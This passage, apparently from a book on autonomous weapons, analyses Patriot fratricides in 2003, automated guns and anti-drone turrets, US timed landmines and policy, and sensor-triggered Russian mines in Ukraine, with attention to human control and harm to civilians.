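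### The Tornado and the F/A-18, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March, Greenwich time. Both crew members died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. As the jet began its descent, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

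The inquiry found many contributory factors besides the transponder. The profile for anti-radiation missiles was very broad because programmers had based it on the many types in the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification system, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

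US Central Command, which ran the war, mainly blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list is more convincing, because transponder failure is predictable and a safe system should be able to handle it.

The second aircraft was an American F/A-18, shot down near Karbala on 2 April. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Accounts conflict on the most important point, whether anyone decided to fire. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

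Hawley, who worked on the Army's later review of the shootings, gives a different account. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18.

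Hawley's version explains more than Central Command's summary, including why operators saw a fast missile when there was only a jet. It also describes a failure that a rule requiring human approval would not easily prevent. The officer's order caused the weapon to fire, so a human had formally authorised the launch, but he did not know, or had forgotten, what the order would do.

Central Command's version is no more reassuring. If the same kind of error misled both batteries, their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. The lookouts and commanders on the Gaza fence had a similar problem when they all judged a target from the same picture.

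Patriot also did its main job in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended, destroying eight and probably the ninth. The two friendly aircraft bring the total to eleven engagements and account for 18 per cent of them, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

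That percentage depends heavily on the small number of enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile, and the board estimated that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they had done so three million times and mistaken an aircraft for a missile only once in a million, they would still have had three false targets and nine real ones. The same arithmetic applies to the sentry guns in Korea. The board said Patriot's largely automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, and asked for more operator control.

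The Air Force responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Army also began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, but in later tests they still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

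### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

The deadliest of these gun accidents on the ground happened in October 2007, when a 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training ground. It killed nine soldiers and injured more than a dozen.

The gun was computerised, and early press reports raised the possibility of a software failure. The South African military suspected a mechanical problem from the start, and the defence minister later announced that the official inquiry had found one. There is no good public evidence that the software selected the soldiers as targets, though writers on autonomous weapons still cite the accident as a case of a robot turning on its crew. If the inquiry was right, the accident was more like Bosack's runaway gun in the DMZ, a machine that goes on firing when nobody wants it to. That can happen to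 a gun with no autonomy. Automation still matters, because a powered gun that can turn and fire very fast leaves the people beside it no time to get away.

### What is left for the operator

Bode and Watts studied 28 air defence systems and concluded that automation had moved operators from active control to passive supervision. Operators who used to find, track and identify aircraft now watch a machine do it, and must notice the rare occasions when it is wrong. They usually have too little to do and then suddenly far too much, which an American general, quoted by Hawley, described as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

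Bode and Watts argue that human control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system picks targets, know what is going on around them, and can question the machine's output. They want a treaty to require these conditions. They also think that militaries have been setting a much lower standard in practice, without debate, by treating a person at a console as sufficient. Hawley, who supports automation in missile defence, agrees with much of this. In his experience, American officials believed that "a warm body at the system's control station" met the legal requirement for human control.

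Bode and Watts examined four cases in detail and chose them because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases cannot show how often supervision works. Their catalogue lists what the systems can do, and they acknowledge that crews may not use the automatic functions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, had found Phalanx and the Israeli rocket-defence system Iron Dome acceptable on the whole, because they operate within tight limits, attack munitions and let a human override them.

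People also shoot down the wrong aircraft when they make the decisions themselves. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Bode and Watts, the ship's instruments were tracking the airliner correctly and the crew disregarded them. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. One crew ejected just before the missile hit, and the other missile passed a plane-length or two behind its target. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. The captain had lost track of events, and the command centre could not help him. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose six crew members survived. Officials have not confirmed the details, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18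 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that a fighter was responsible, which would mean a human pilot fired.

An article in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further, arguing that some weapons, such as ship self-defence systems, work less well with a human in the loop. This is hard to dispute when a missile is three seconds from impact.

The other cases do not show that a machine would have done better. Before the *Gettysburg* fired, the data link between ships and aircraft and the electronic identification system had both been failing, so an automatic battery relying on the same data would have had the same false picture. Telling operators to trust the system more would have helped in the *Vincennes* case in 1988 but done harm in the Tornado case in 2003. Operators need to know when to trust it, and that takes long training and more time than they usually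 have.

According to the MIT slides, failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while launching wrongly could bring down a friendly aircraft and kill fewer than ten people. That comparison is reasonable for a chemical warhead falling on a city, but not where airliners are flying. In January 2020 an Iranian crew, warned to expect American cruise missiles, shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors. They probably fired manually, since an airliner behaves so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused the two.

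### Anti-drone turrets

Automatic guns have spread to many more places because of cheap drones. Patriot interceptors cost millions of dollars each, so armies want a weapon that fires ordinary bullets. Drones are small and move unpredictably, and a soldier with a machine gun usually misses them.

The Bullfrog, made by Allen Control Systems in Texas, puts a standard 7.62-millimetre machine gun on a motorised mount with cameras and software that finds, tracks and aims at drones. When the company showed it to the Pentagon in 2024, an operator approved the engagement, but the company said the gun could work fully autonomously if the government wanted that. As with the Super aEgis II in Korea, the buyer therefore decides whether a human must confirm an engagement.

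Ukraine has been trying similar guns in combat. Its Sky Sentinel turret carries a heavy machine gun and uses AI to track and hit Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. In 2025 UNITED24 Media reported that a prototype had shot down six of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the outlet belongs to the state's fundraising campaign and did not say how many drones got past the turret. The turret's developers said it needed very little human involvement, which could mean that a supervisor can stop it from firing or that someone still approves each burst.

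Short reaction time is a weaker argument for automatic fire with these guns than with Phalanx. A Shahed flies at roughly 50 metres a second and takes 20 seconds to cover a kilometre, six times as long as the missile in the earlier example. An operator who can see the drone has time to approve a shot. Velez-Green's point about simultaneous attacks is a better argument, since Russia sends Shaheds in large groups, but it would justify an automatic mode only during a mass attack.

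Mistakes by anti-drone guns could also do more harm than the name suggests. The land version of Phalanx fires rounds that self-destruct, but ordinary machine-gun bullets fall back to the ground, often in the city the gun is protecting. Nearly every drone over a front line is military, but a small flying object over an American base may well be a hobbyist's drone, a light aircraft or a bird.

### The Pentagon's order to hurry

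Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wants such weapons at American bases sooner. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, describes a five-page memo dated 28 September and published on 2 October. It aims to speed up safety reviews and the approval of radio frequencies and software. Software approval for tested systems would take days or weeks instead of months. Officials must treat any delay in handling a request as an operational risk.

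A second version, dated 5 November, is a corrected copy of the same memo. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the corrections mostly concern which lawyers handle the reviews. The corrected memo instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body.

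Neither article mentions any change to who approves a shot. The memo covers jammers and other equipment as well as guns, and the legal and safety reviews remain. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases are already exempt from senior review. Drones over bases are a real threat, and some of the delays were probably pointless. But an official who refuses a request now creates a record of the risk of refusing, and the articles mention no similar record when an official approves a gun too early. The Army had warnings about Patriot from 1992 onwards and ignored the people urging caution.

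## American mines that expire on a timer or fire on command

Nobody can switch off an ordinary land mine when the danger has passed, as a ship's crew can with Phalanx. The United States has tried to limit the harm its mines do without giving them better sensors. Some American mines blow themselves up after a set time, which shortens the period in which they can kill the wrong person. Other munitions explode only when fired by a soldier, who may be able to see who is there and hold fire.

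### How the timers work

The US military calls an ordinary mine "persistent" because it stays dangerous for years unless someone clears it or sets it off. Its scatterable mines, most of which lie on the surface, are not persistent. Aircraft, artillery or truck-mounted launchers scatter them. The best-known type, Gator, comes in a cluster bomb. The US Air Force's version holds 72 anti-tank mines, plus 22 anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers from disarming the anti-tank ones.

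GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office on American mines in the 1991 Gulf War, gives the fullest public account of how these mines behave. Most of them can be set to last 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. After landing, a mine waits long enough for the people who launched it to get away, then tests its circuits. About one in 200 fails the test and blows up immediately. The others stay active until something sets them off or their time runs out. They self-destruct between 80 and 100 per cent of the way through the set time, so a four-hour mine may explode at any point after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

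As a backup, in case the self-destruct mechanism fails, the mine's battery should run down within 120 days.

While it is active, a timed mine is no better than a persistent one at distinguishing between targets. Gator's anti-personnel mine puts out tripwires, and its anti-tank mine reacts to the magnetic effect of a large vehicle. A timed mine's only advantage is that it is active for less time, so fewer people come near it. A four-hour mine is active for a ninetieth of the time of a fifteen-day one. That may be very safe on an empty road at night, but on a village street four hours is plenty of time for someone to walk into a wire. Self-destruction is also an explosion, and anyone standing beside the mine gets no warning.

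### What the treaty allows

The technical annex to the CCW's mines protocol, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), limits how often these mechanisms may fail. The limits apply to all anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft or artillery, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Counting the backup mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

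Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them arm:

- On day 30, up to 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 may still be lying there unexploded.
- On day 120, up to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 may still work as mines.

If a design only just meets the 10 per cent limit, its battery backup has to disable at least 990 of the remaining 1,000 mines, or 99 per cent. A design with a more reliable self-destruct mechanism could have a less reliable backup and still comply.

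Ten live mines out of 10,000 is a huge improvement on persistent mines. But the 990 dead ones still contain explosive and look exactly like the ten that work, so clearance teams and farmers have to treat all 1,000 as live. How long the land stays closed therefore depends on all 1,000. The annex also sets no limit on how many of them can still work between day 30 and day 120, so all 1,000 could be live during that period.

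The limits count only "activated" mines, so they leave out any that never armed after landing. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines may be persistent if soldiers mark, fence and monitor the area and clear it before they leave. The protocol requires anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance to have a self-destruction or neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and it gives no percentages for them. Hand-laid anti-vehicle mines need no timer.

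### The mines left in Kuwait

The American figures were far better than the treaty required. The Pentagon told the auditors that 99.99 per cent of its timed mines self-destruct as designed, and that the battery backup is even more reliable. Its mine programme office had tested almost 67,000 of them on a proving ground over 14 years without finding a live mine afterwards. The Washington Times (2020) reported that officials put the chance of an anti-personnel mine outlasting its set period at six in a million.

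During the Gulf War, American forces reported using 117,634 scatterable mines and no persistent ones. At the Pentagon's failure rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. Kuwait then divided its battlefields into seven sectors for clearance. In one sector, the American contractor Conventional Munitions Systems reported 1,977 unexploded American scatterable mines.

The Pentagon called the GAO's report flawed and the contractor's data unreliable, with some justification. The contractor counted 746 dud anti-tank mines of a type fired by artillery, but the Marines, the only service to report using that type, said they had fired 432. Either the clearance teams misidentified some mines or the Marines fired more than they recorded.

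Leaving out the artillery mines altogether doesn't rescue the Pentagon's figure. The contractor found 1,046 Gator mines in its sector, about 0.9 per cent of the 116,770 that aircraft dropped in the whole war. That is roughly ninety times the claimed failure rate, before counting the other six sectors or anything in Iraq. The Army's own field manual of 1998 also contradicts the claim, since it puts the share of scatterable mines that fail to self-destruct at 2 to 5 per cent. For 10,000 mines, the competing figures are:

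| | Treaty limit | Army field manual | Pentagon claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fail to self-destruct on time | 1,000 | 200 to 500 | 1 |
| Still work as mines after the backup | 10 | no figure | fewer than 1 |

Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. In Gator trials, 97 per cent of the anti-tank mines and 95 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that survived landing armed themselves. If the same happened in the Gulf, around 4,000 Gators never armed. Their timers would not have started, so they would have remained as duds without counting as self-destruct failures. That could account for everything the contractor found, and the Pentagon's 99.99 per cent figure could still be true of the mines that did arm.

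However, the former employees whom the auditors interviewed, most of them experienced in bomb disposal, said they had treated the duds as hazardous when clearing the sector. Some believed they had seen Gators explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. A mine that explodes this way is arguably not "functioning as a mine" in the annex's sense, but it can still kill anyone nearby. The Army's manuals also warned that timed mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces, and a proving ground may have had little of those.

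The programme office's claim that timed mines leave no hazardous mines on the battlefield does not hold. The mines may well have met the treaty's limits, since 1 to 5 per cent is well below 10 per cent. But nobody recorded which duds were live, so it is impossible to tell whether more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days.

The military benefit is no clearer. No service reported any enemy casualties, lost vehicles or blocked movements attributable to American mines, including the Gators dropped to catch Iraq's Scud launchers. The mines may still have helped, because mines can work by keeping an enemy away, as Iran's did in the Strait of Hormuz, and the war's records were poor. But some American commanders avoided using mines because their own troops might have to cross the same ground.

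### Gator mines near Shiraz

In March 2026, photographs from a village on the southern edge of Shiraz, in Iran, appeared to show Gator anti-tank mines. CBS News (2026) reported that three weapons experts had identified the mines for the research group Bellingcat, and that the United States is the only country in that war known to have them. According to the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), one photograph shows a fitting that the mine has only when it comes from an air-dropped bomb. US Central Command declined to comment.

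The identification is strong, but the evidence on casualties is weaker. Iranian state television reported that several people had died and that some mines had exploded after people handled them. Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist accompanied by government representatives, told reporters that witnesses had shown him where a 31-year-old father was killed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He saw four mines in the village.

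The pictures show no anti-personnel mines, but this is weak evidence that there were none. An ordinary Air Force Gator bomb carries 94 mines, 72 of them anti-tank, so four chosen at random would all be anti-tank about a third of the time ((72/94)⁴ ≈ 0.34). Anti-personnel mines are also typically smaller and easier to miss.

People on foot seldom fit an anti-tank mine's target profile, but the reported deaths, if they happened as described, occurred when people picked up objects a little larger than a tuna can. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that the timer adds to the danger, because the mine may explode hours or days later beside someone who does not know it is there. The timer protects people who arrive after it has expired, but those who live where the mines land need a warning. In a letter to Hegseth, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch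 asked whether American forces had given one.

### Weapons that a soldier fires

The simplest alternative to a timer is to have a person fire the mine. The American Claymore is a curved case that stands above ground and throws steel balls in one direction. A soldier normally watches the ground in front of it and fires it from a short distance away. The GAO lists it as a command-detonated mine with no self-destruct mechanism. It has little need for one when used this way, because it does not fire until someone presses the switch, although a Claymore left behind still contains explosive.

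Soldiers can also set a Claymore to fire when someone disturbs a tripwire. Only the trigger changes, but the victim now sets off the mine, which makes it an autonomous weapon rather than a remote-controlled one under the ICRC's definition. Used this way, it differs little from the SM-70 on the East German fence.

The mines protocol follows the same division. It classifies hand-placed munitions fired by remote control as "other devices", not as mines. The tripwire version comes under the rules for anti-personnel mines. Because its fragments spread over less than 90 degrees, soldiers may use it without a fence for up to 72 hours, but only right beside their own unit and while they watch the area to keep civilians out.

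Finland developed its jumping charge while the Ottawa Convention still bound the country. The charge springs into the air and bursts, scattering fragments over the ground below, much like the old American M-16 mine that soldiers called the "Bouncing Betty". The M-16 fires when someone steps on it or catches its wire, but a soldier decides when to set off the jumping charge. Because no victim can trigger it, Finland could have a weapon with the same effect and still comply with the treaty.

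### Spider and the override

A Claymore needs a soldier close by, but Spider, a networked American munition, lets one operator cover a much larger area from farther away. Each unit has six small grenade launchers pointing in different directions and puts out thin trip lines. Pulling a line signals the operator, who decides whether to launch a grenade.

The original design also included what the Army called a battlefield override, which would have let the trip lines fire the grenades directly. The military argued that without it, the obstacle would be useless if a position lost its radio link or its operator during an attack. Campaigners against mines objected that a single command could then turn Spider, bought as an alternative to mines, into an ordinary victim-activated anti-personnel mine. The Army eventually fielded Spider without the override.

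The campaigners were right about what the override would have done. DoDAAM offered buyers much the same choice with its border gun. The Army also had reason to worry, as Hamas's attack on the Gaza fence later showed. An override used only briefly during an assault would have been less dangerous than a permanent one, but someone under attack would have had to remember to turn it off.

Without the override, Spider is nominally remote-controlled, but whether it protects civilians any better than a mine depends on what the operator can see. If she has a camera on the spot, or another soldier watching it, she can recognise a child or a goat. If she only has a signal that something pulled a line, she can't tell who or what it was, and firing on that signal has the same effect as a tripwire mine. She also has little time. Someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers ten metres in about seven seconds,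 so she has to decide almost immediately if she wants to hit him near the line.

### American policy from 2004 to 2026

American presidents have disagreed mainly over whether a timer makes an anti-personnel mine acceptable. In 2004 George W. Bush decided that it did. His administration kept timed mines available but would use persistent ones only in Korea until 2010 and nowhere after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022). In 2014 Barack Obama ended the production of all anti-personnel mines, including timed ones, and their use outside the Korean Peninsula. In 2020 the first Trump administration allowed timed mines anywhere in the world again, according to the Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines*.

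Joe Biden returned to Obama's landmine policy in June 2022 (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*), but made an exception in late 2024 by approving anti-personnel mines for Ukraine (Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). American forces' own use of these mines hardly changed as the policy shifted. They last deployed them in 1991, apart from a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002, according to the Stimson Center.

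A memo from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, confirms newspaper reports from December 2025 that Biden's limits had been reversed. In the memo, signed and dated 2 December 2025, Hegseth records that Trump had rescinded the 2022 policy, orders a review within 90 days and puts an interim policy into force immediately. The interim policy has no geographic limits. It lets regional commanders authorise mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and requires them to notify the defence secretary only afterwards. When asked what the same phrase meant in the 2020 policy, a Pentagon official replied that "war is exceptional".

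The memo keeps the commitment not to use persistent mines. In one respect it goes further than the protocol, because it requires every activated mine, including hand-laid and anti-vehicle mines, to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a backup. However, it gives no failure rate of its own and describes mines that "reliably self-destruct and self-deactivate" as posing no long-term hazard, an assumption that the Kuwaiti clearance reports call into question. It also orders the services to keep checking the reliability of their stocks.

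The review was due to finish by the start of March 2026, but the Pentagon has apparently not published a new policy. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, updated its guide to land mines after that date and still lists the December memo as current policy. The interim rules were therefore probably in force when the mines fell near Shiraz. Biden's limits covered only anti-personnel mines, so they would have ruled out a Gator bomb with its usual mix of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, but not a drop of anti-tank mines alone. This is why it matters whether there were anti-personnel mines in the village.

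### Mines that soldiers can switch on and off

The memo also lets the services buy obstacles that soldiers can activate remotely when a threat is near and deactivate when it has passed. The Army has been developing an anti-vehicle mine of this kind, the XM343, for its truck-mounted Volcano launcher. Other new anti-vehicle mines classify the vehicles they detect.

With a remote switch, a soldier decides when the minefield is active, but a passing vehicle still sets off the mine. Under the ICRC's definition, the mine is therefore autonomous while it is on, unlike one that a soldier detonates remotely. The switch is an improvement on a timer because a commander can keep the field inactive until tanks approach and turn it off for an ambulance or a column of refugees. A mine on a fifteen-day timer stays live for its full term even if a ceasefire begins the next morning.

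If a mine switches itself off when it loses its radio link, civilians are safer, but an enemy can open a path by jamming the signal. If it stays on, the commander can no longer stop it. Spider's designers faced much the same problem, and the Pentagon's memo does not specify what the new mines should do when they lose the link.

The Army is also automating mine-laying. A Volcano launcher on a vehicle can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres, roughly one for every 135 square metres. In May 2026, at Camp Grayling in Michigan, soldiers fired a driverless version remotely and then had it lay two minefields without human help, according to Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*. Using a driverless vehicle keeps the crew out of range of enemy fire, but it also removes the people best placed to notice a farmhouse at the edge of the field. The Army calls the system Autonomous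 Volcano because of its driverless truck, but the mines were already autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

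## Sensor-triggered land mines in Ukraine and on NATO's eastern border

A timer limits how long a mine can kill the wrong person, but it does not help the mine tell people apart. Some mines in the war in Ukraine have sensors that are supposed to distinguish between targets. Russia's POM-3 responds to footsteps and its PTKM-1R to the noise and vibration of vehicles, and each compares what it detects with stored signatures. Some claims about these mines go well beyond what anyone outside Russia has tested.

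### The POM-3

The POM-3, also known as Medallion, is an anti-personnel mine that stands on the ground with a seismic sensor pressed into the soil. Mick F. and Jenzen-Jones write in *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)* that it fires when the vibrations it picks up are similar enough to a stored signature and are growing stronger, which suggests that someone is walking towards it. It then throws its warhead 1 to 1.5 metres into the air, where it bursts. They give an effective range of 8 to 13 metres, depending on whether the victim wears protective equipment, while Human Rights Watch (2022) gives 16 metres. A POM-3 can therefore kill someone who never touched it, and anyone walking with them, whereas a pressure mine mostly injures the person who steps on it.

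There is strong evidence that Russia has used the POM-3 in Ukraine. Ukrainian bomb technicians found POM-3s in the Kharkiv region on 28 March 2022, along with a canister whose markings show that Russia made it in 2021. According to Human Rights Watch, Ukraine had neither the mine nor its launcher. The launcher is a truck that fires mine-filled rockets 5 to 15 kilometres, and Mick F. and Jenzen-Jones estimate that a full load of 50 rockets could scatter 600 POM-3s. A video from the Kharkiv area shows two of these trucks firing all their rockets. The launcher can also scatter anti-vehicle mines, so the video alone does not show how many POM-3s landed.

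The most plausible claim about the sensor is that it can distinguish a person from an animal or a vehicle, since people and deer do walk differently. *Explosive Ordnance Guide for Ukraine* (Seddon, 2025), a reference work for bomb disposal teams, describes this ability as reported, not established. It would not protect civilians, and if anything would make the mine more dangerous to them, because a deer would not set it off before a person came along.

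Another claim is that the mine has artificial intelligence that recognises friendly soldiers. Mick F. and Jenzen-Jones found no independent confirmation of this. Given what is publicly known about the mine's sensors, they consider it implausible that it can distinguish soldiers from civilians. A seismic sensor might register that someone is heavy or walks in step with others, but a farmer carrying a sack could produce much the same signal as a soldier carrying a pack. They allow that the mine may also have a magnetic sensor, or that its designers planned one, which might detect a person carrying a lot of metal, such as a rifle or a spade.

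In June 2024 a POM-3 went off during clearance work at Shebekino in Russia, according to Fenix Insight's *POM-3 unintentional detonation during clearance in Russia* (2024). Reports differ on how many people it hurt. The accident is only weak evidence that the mine can't recognise friendly soldiers, since someone may have disturbed it and the clearers may not have been soldiers. It does illustrate a problem with clearing POM-3s, because deminers normally approach a mine on foot and this one is designed to fire when a person does that.

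The POM-3 reportedly has a self-destruct mechanism, but Seddon says that its time settings are not known. No reliability figures are public, so there is no way to check whether it meets the mines protocol's 10 per cent limit on self-destruct failures. The photographs from Kharkiv show some POM-3s that failed to deploy properly.

### The PTKM-1R

The PTKM-1R is an anti-vehicle mine that attacks from above, where a tank's armour is thinnest. *Russian PTKM-1R Top-attack Anti-vehicle Mine Documented in Ukraine (2022)* (Senft, 2022) describes how the mine works. Its acoustic and seismic sensors detect a vehicle up to 100 metres away, and it compares the vehicle's noise and vibration with a database. Once the vehicle is within 50 metres, the mine tilts towards it and launches a warhead about 30 metres into the air. The warhead scans the ground with infrared and radar sensors and, once over the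 target, fires a metal slug down into the vehicle's roof.

The PTKM-1R resembles CAPTOR, the American sea mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. Both rely on a library of recorded sounds and can strike some distance from where they were laid. But CAPTOR lay in the deep ocean, where there is hardly any civilian traffic to mistake for a target, while Seddon expects to find the PTKM-1R near roads and other ground that vehicles use.

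Photographs from late April 2022 appeared to show the mine deployed in Ukraine, according to *PTKM-1R* (2022), an article on the weapons site The Armourer's Bench. The article also says Russia had adopted the mine only on a limited basis. Ukrainian special forces later captured several in the Kharkiv region, according to Militarnyi's *SOF operators in the Kharkiv Region captured the latest Russian PTKM-1R* (2022). This is good evidence that Russian troops had the mine in Ukraine, but photographs of unfired mines don't show how well they tell vehicles apart.

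The claim that the PTKM-1R can tell military vehicles from civilian ones rests only on the seller's word. Russia's arms export agency says the mine hits only vehicles that match set parameters for noise and ground vibration, according to Defence Blog. Forces News' *The PTKM-1R* goes further and describes it as designed to ignore civilian vehicles. The mine may well ignore a family car, which sounds nothing like a tank. Bulldozers, tracked excavators and heavy farm machinery are harder to distinguish, and no published trial shows how the mine responds to them. Seddon's guide, written for people who might have to deal with the mine, says that little is known about it.

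The warhead uses its own sensors to look for a vehicle after launch, so if a tank and an ambulance are close together, a mine triggered by the tank may attack the ambulance.

According to Senft, the American M93 Hornet, a very similar mine from the 1990s, required an operator to confirm each firing by remote control. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour takes six seconds to travel the 50 metres between the edge of the PTKM-1R's detection range and the point where it can fire, which would leave an operator little time to confirm. Each Hornet cost $119,190 in 1996, and the United States ended the programme the next year after making 441.

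### Magnetic mines and mines laid by drone

Most of the anti-vehicle mines in Ukraine are much simpler. Both sides use the Soviet TM-62, which normally explodes under a weight of at least 150 kilograms, though some have a magnetic fuze, according to Finabel (2023), an organisation for cooperation between European armies. A magnetic mine can fire without a wheel or track pressing on it, so it can explode under the middle of a tank. A tractor is also a large mass of steel and can trigger it too. Some magnetic mines respond to metal detectors, so a deminer can set them off while searching for them.

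Russia also has two scatterable magnetic mines, the PTM-3 and PTM-4. Seddon reports that nobody has established how strong a magnetic signal is needed to set off the PTM-4, whose self-destruct settings reportedly run from 8 hours to 120 days. The PTM-3 should destroy itself within a day. Drones have widely laid a modified version with added sensors that react to small movements, so a person who nudges one can set it off, though the mine is nominally meant for tanks. Under the Ottawa Convention, an anti-handling device, which fires when someone tampers with a mine, does not by itself turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine, even though it may kill a villager who moves the mine to clear a path. Sauer misreads the convention when he writes that it exempts anti-vehicle mines only if they have no such device.

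Drones became a regular way of laying mines in late 2023. Russian forces have since posted images online of at least four types of anti-personnel mine and two types of anti-vehicle mine delivered by drone, according to findings by the Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by anti-mine campaigners, reported in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). In Kherson, drones have dropped camouflaged "butterfly" mines, which are small plastic pressure mines, onto city-centre streets, according to *Landmines* (2026), a factsheet by the mine-clearing charity Humanity & Inclusion. Paul Heslop, the UN's senior mine-action adviser in Ukraine, said the battlefield had become "a lot deeper, a lot wider and a lot more lethal" in UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026).

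Drones can make mines more dangerous without any new sensor. They can drop mines on a road that deminers cleared the day before, behind any fence or warning sign, and they can keep deminers away. Residents of Antonivka, near Kherson, told researchers that clearance teams had stopped coming because drones attacked vehicles, according to Just Security. One man and his neighbour had started destroying the mines themselves with a long stick and gunfire.

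Russia is outside the Ottawa Convention but has joined the CCW's mines protocol, which prohibits dropping anti-personnel mines from aircraft unless they have a self-destruct mechanism and a backup. Humanity & Inclusion lists the PMN-4, an ordinary pressure mine, among the mines laid by drone, and Seddon's description of it mentions no self-destruct mechanism. If it has none, dropping it from a drone would violate the protocol.

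Ukraine's own use is less well documented. Human Rights Watch (2025) says photographs and videos increasingly indicate that Ukrainian forces are using anti-personnel mines, though the scale is unclear, and that Ukraine appears to be making mines for drones to lay. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Rising, 2026) reports that the Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition also found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines. Some Ukrainian drone pilots drop anti-tank mines directly onto Russian vehicles, according to Militarnyi's *Anti-Tank Mines Dropped by Ukrainian Drones Target and Damage Russian Armor*. The pilot chooses the target in these attacks, but if the same mine is left on a road, its fuze determines which vehicle it hits.

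Ukraine's defence ministry had counted 1,757 people harmed by mines and other explosive objects by the end of October 2026, including 510 dead, according to NV's *510 people killed by mines and explosive objects in Ukraine* (2026). The real number is probably higher, because access to occupied areas is limited. Neither this count nor the UN's separates mines with advanced sensors from old pressure mines and unexploded shells, so nobody knows how many civilians the POM-3 and PTKM-1R have hurt.

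### PARM and Sauer's proposed replacement

Sauer thinks that better sensors could make anti-tank mines safer for civilians. He starts with Ukraine's failed offensive of 2023, in which Russian minefields, with anti-tank mines stacked on top of each other in places, helped to stop Western-supplied armour. NATO countries near Russia concluded that they needed anti-tank mines too. Sauer argues that since armies are going to lay these mines, they should lay ones with better sensors.

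His example is PARM, the German roadside mine with a fibre-optic cable that a car can cross safely but a tank sets off. The mine also fires if the cable breaks, which tends to happen under tank tracks, so presumably a bulldozer could set it off too. PARM deactivates itself after a set period, but nobody can switch it off remotely before then. According to Seddon, a later version, PARM 2, can use an infrared sensor and stays active for up to 30 days, and soldiers can also fire it on command. His guide covers weapons that are only likely to turn up in Ukraine as well as confirmed ones, so the entry does not prove that anyone has laid a PARM 2 there.

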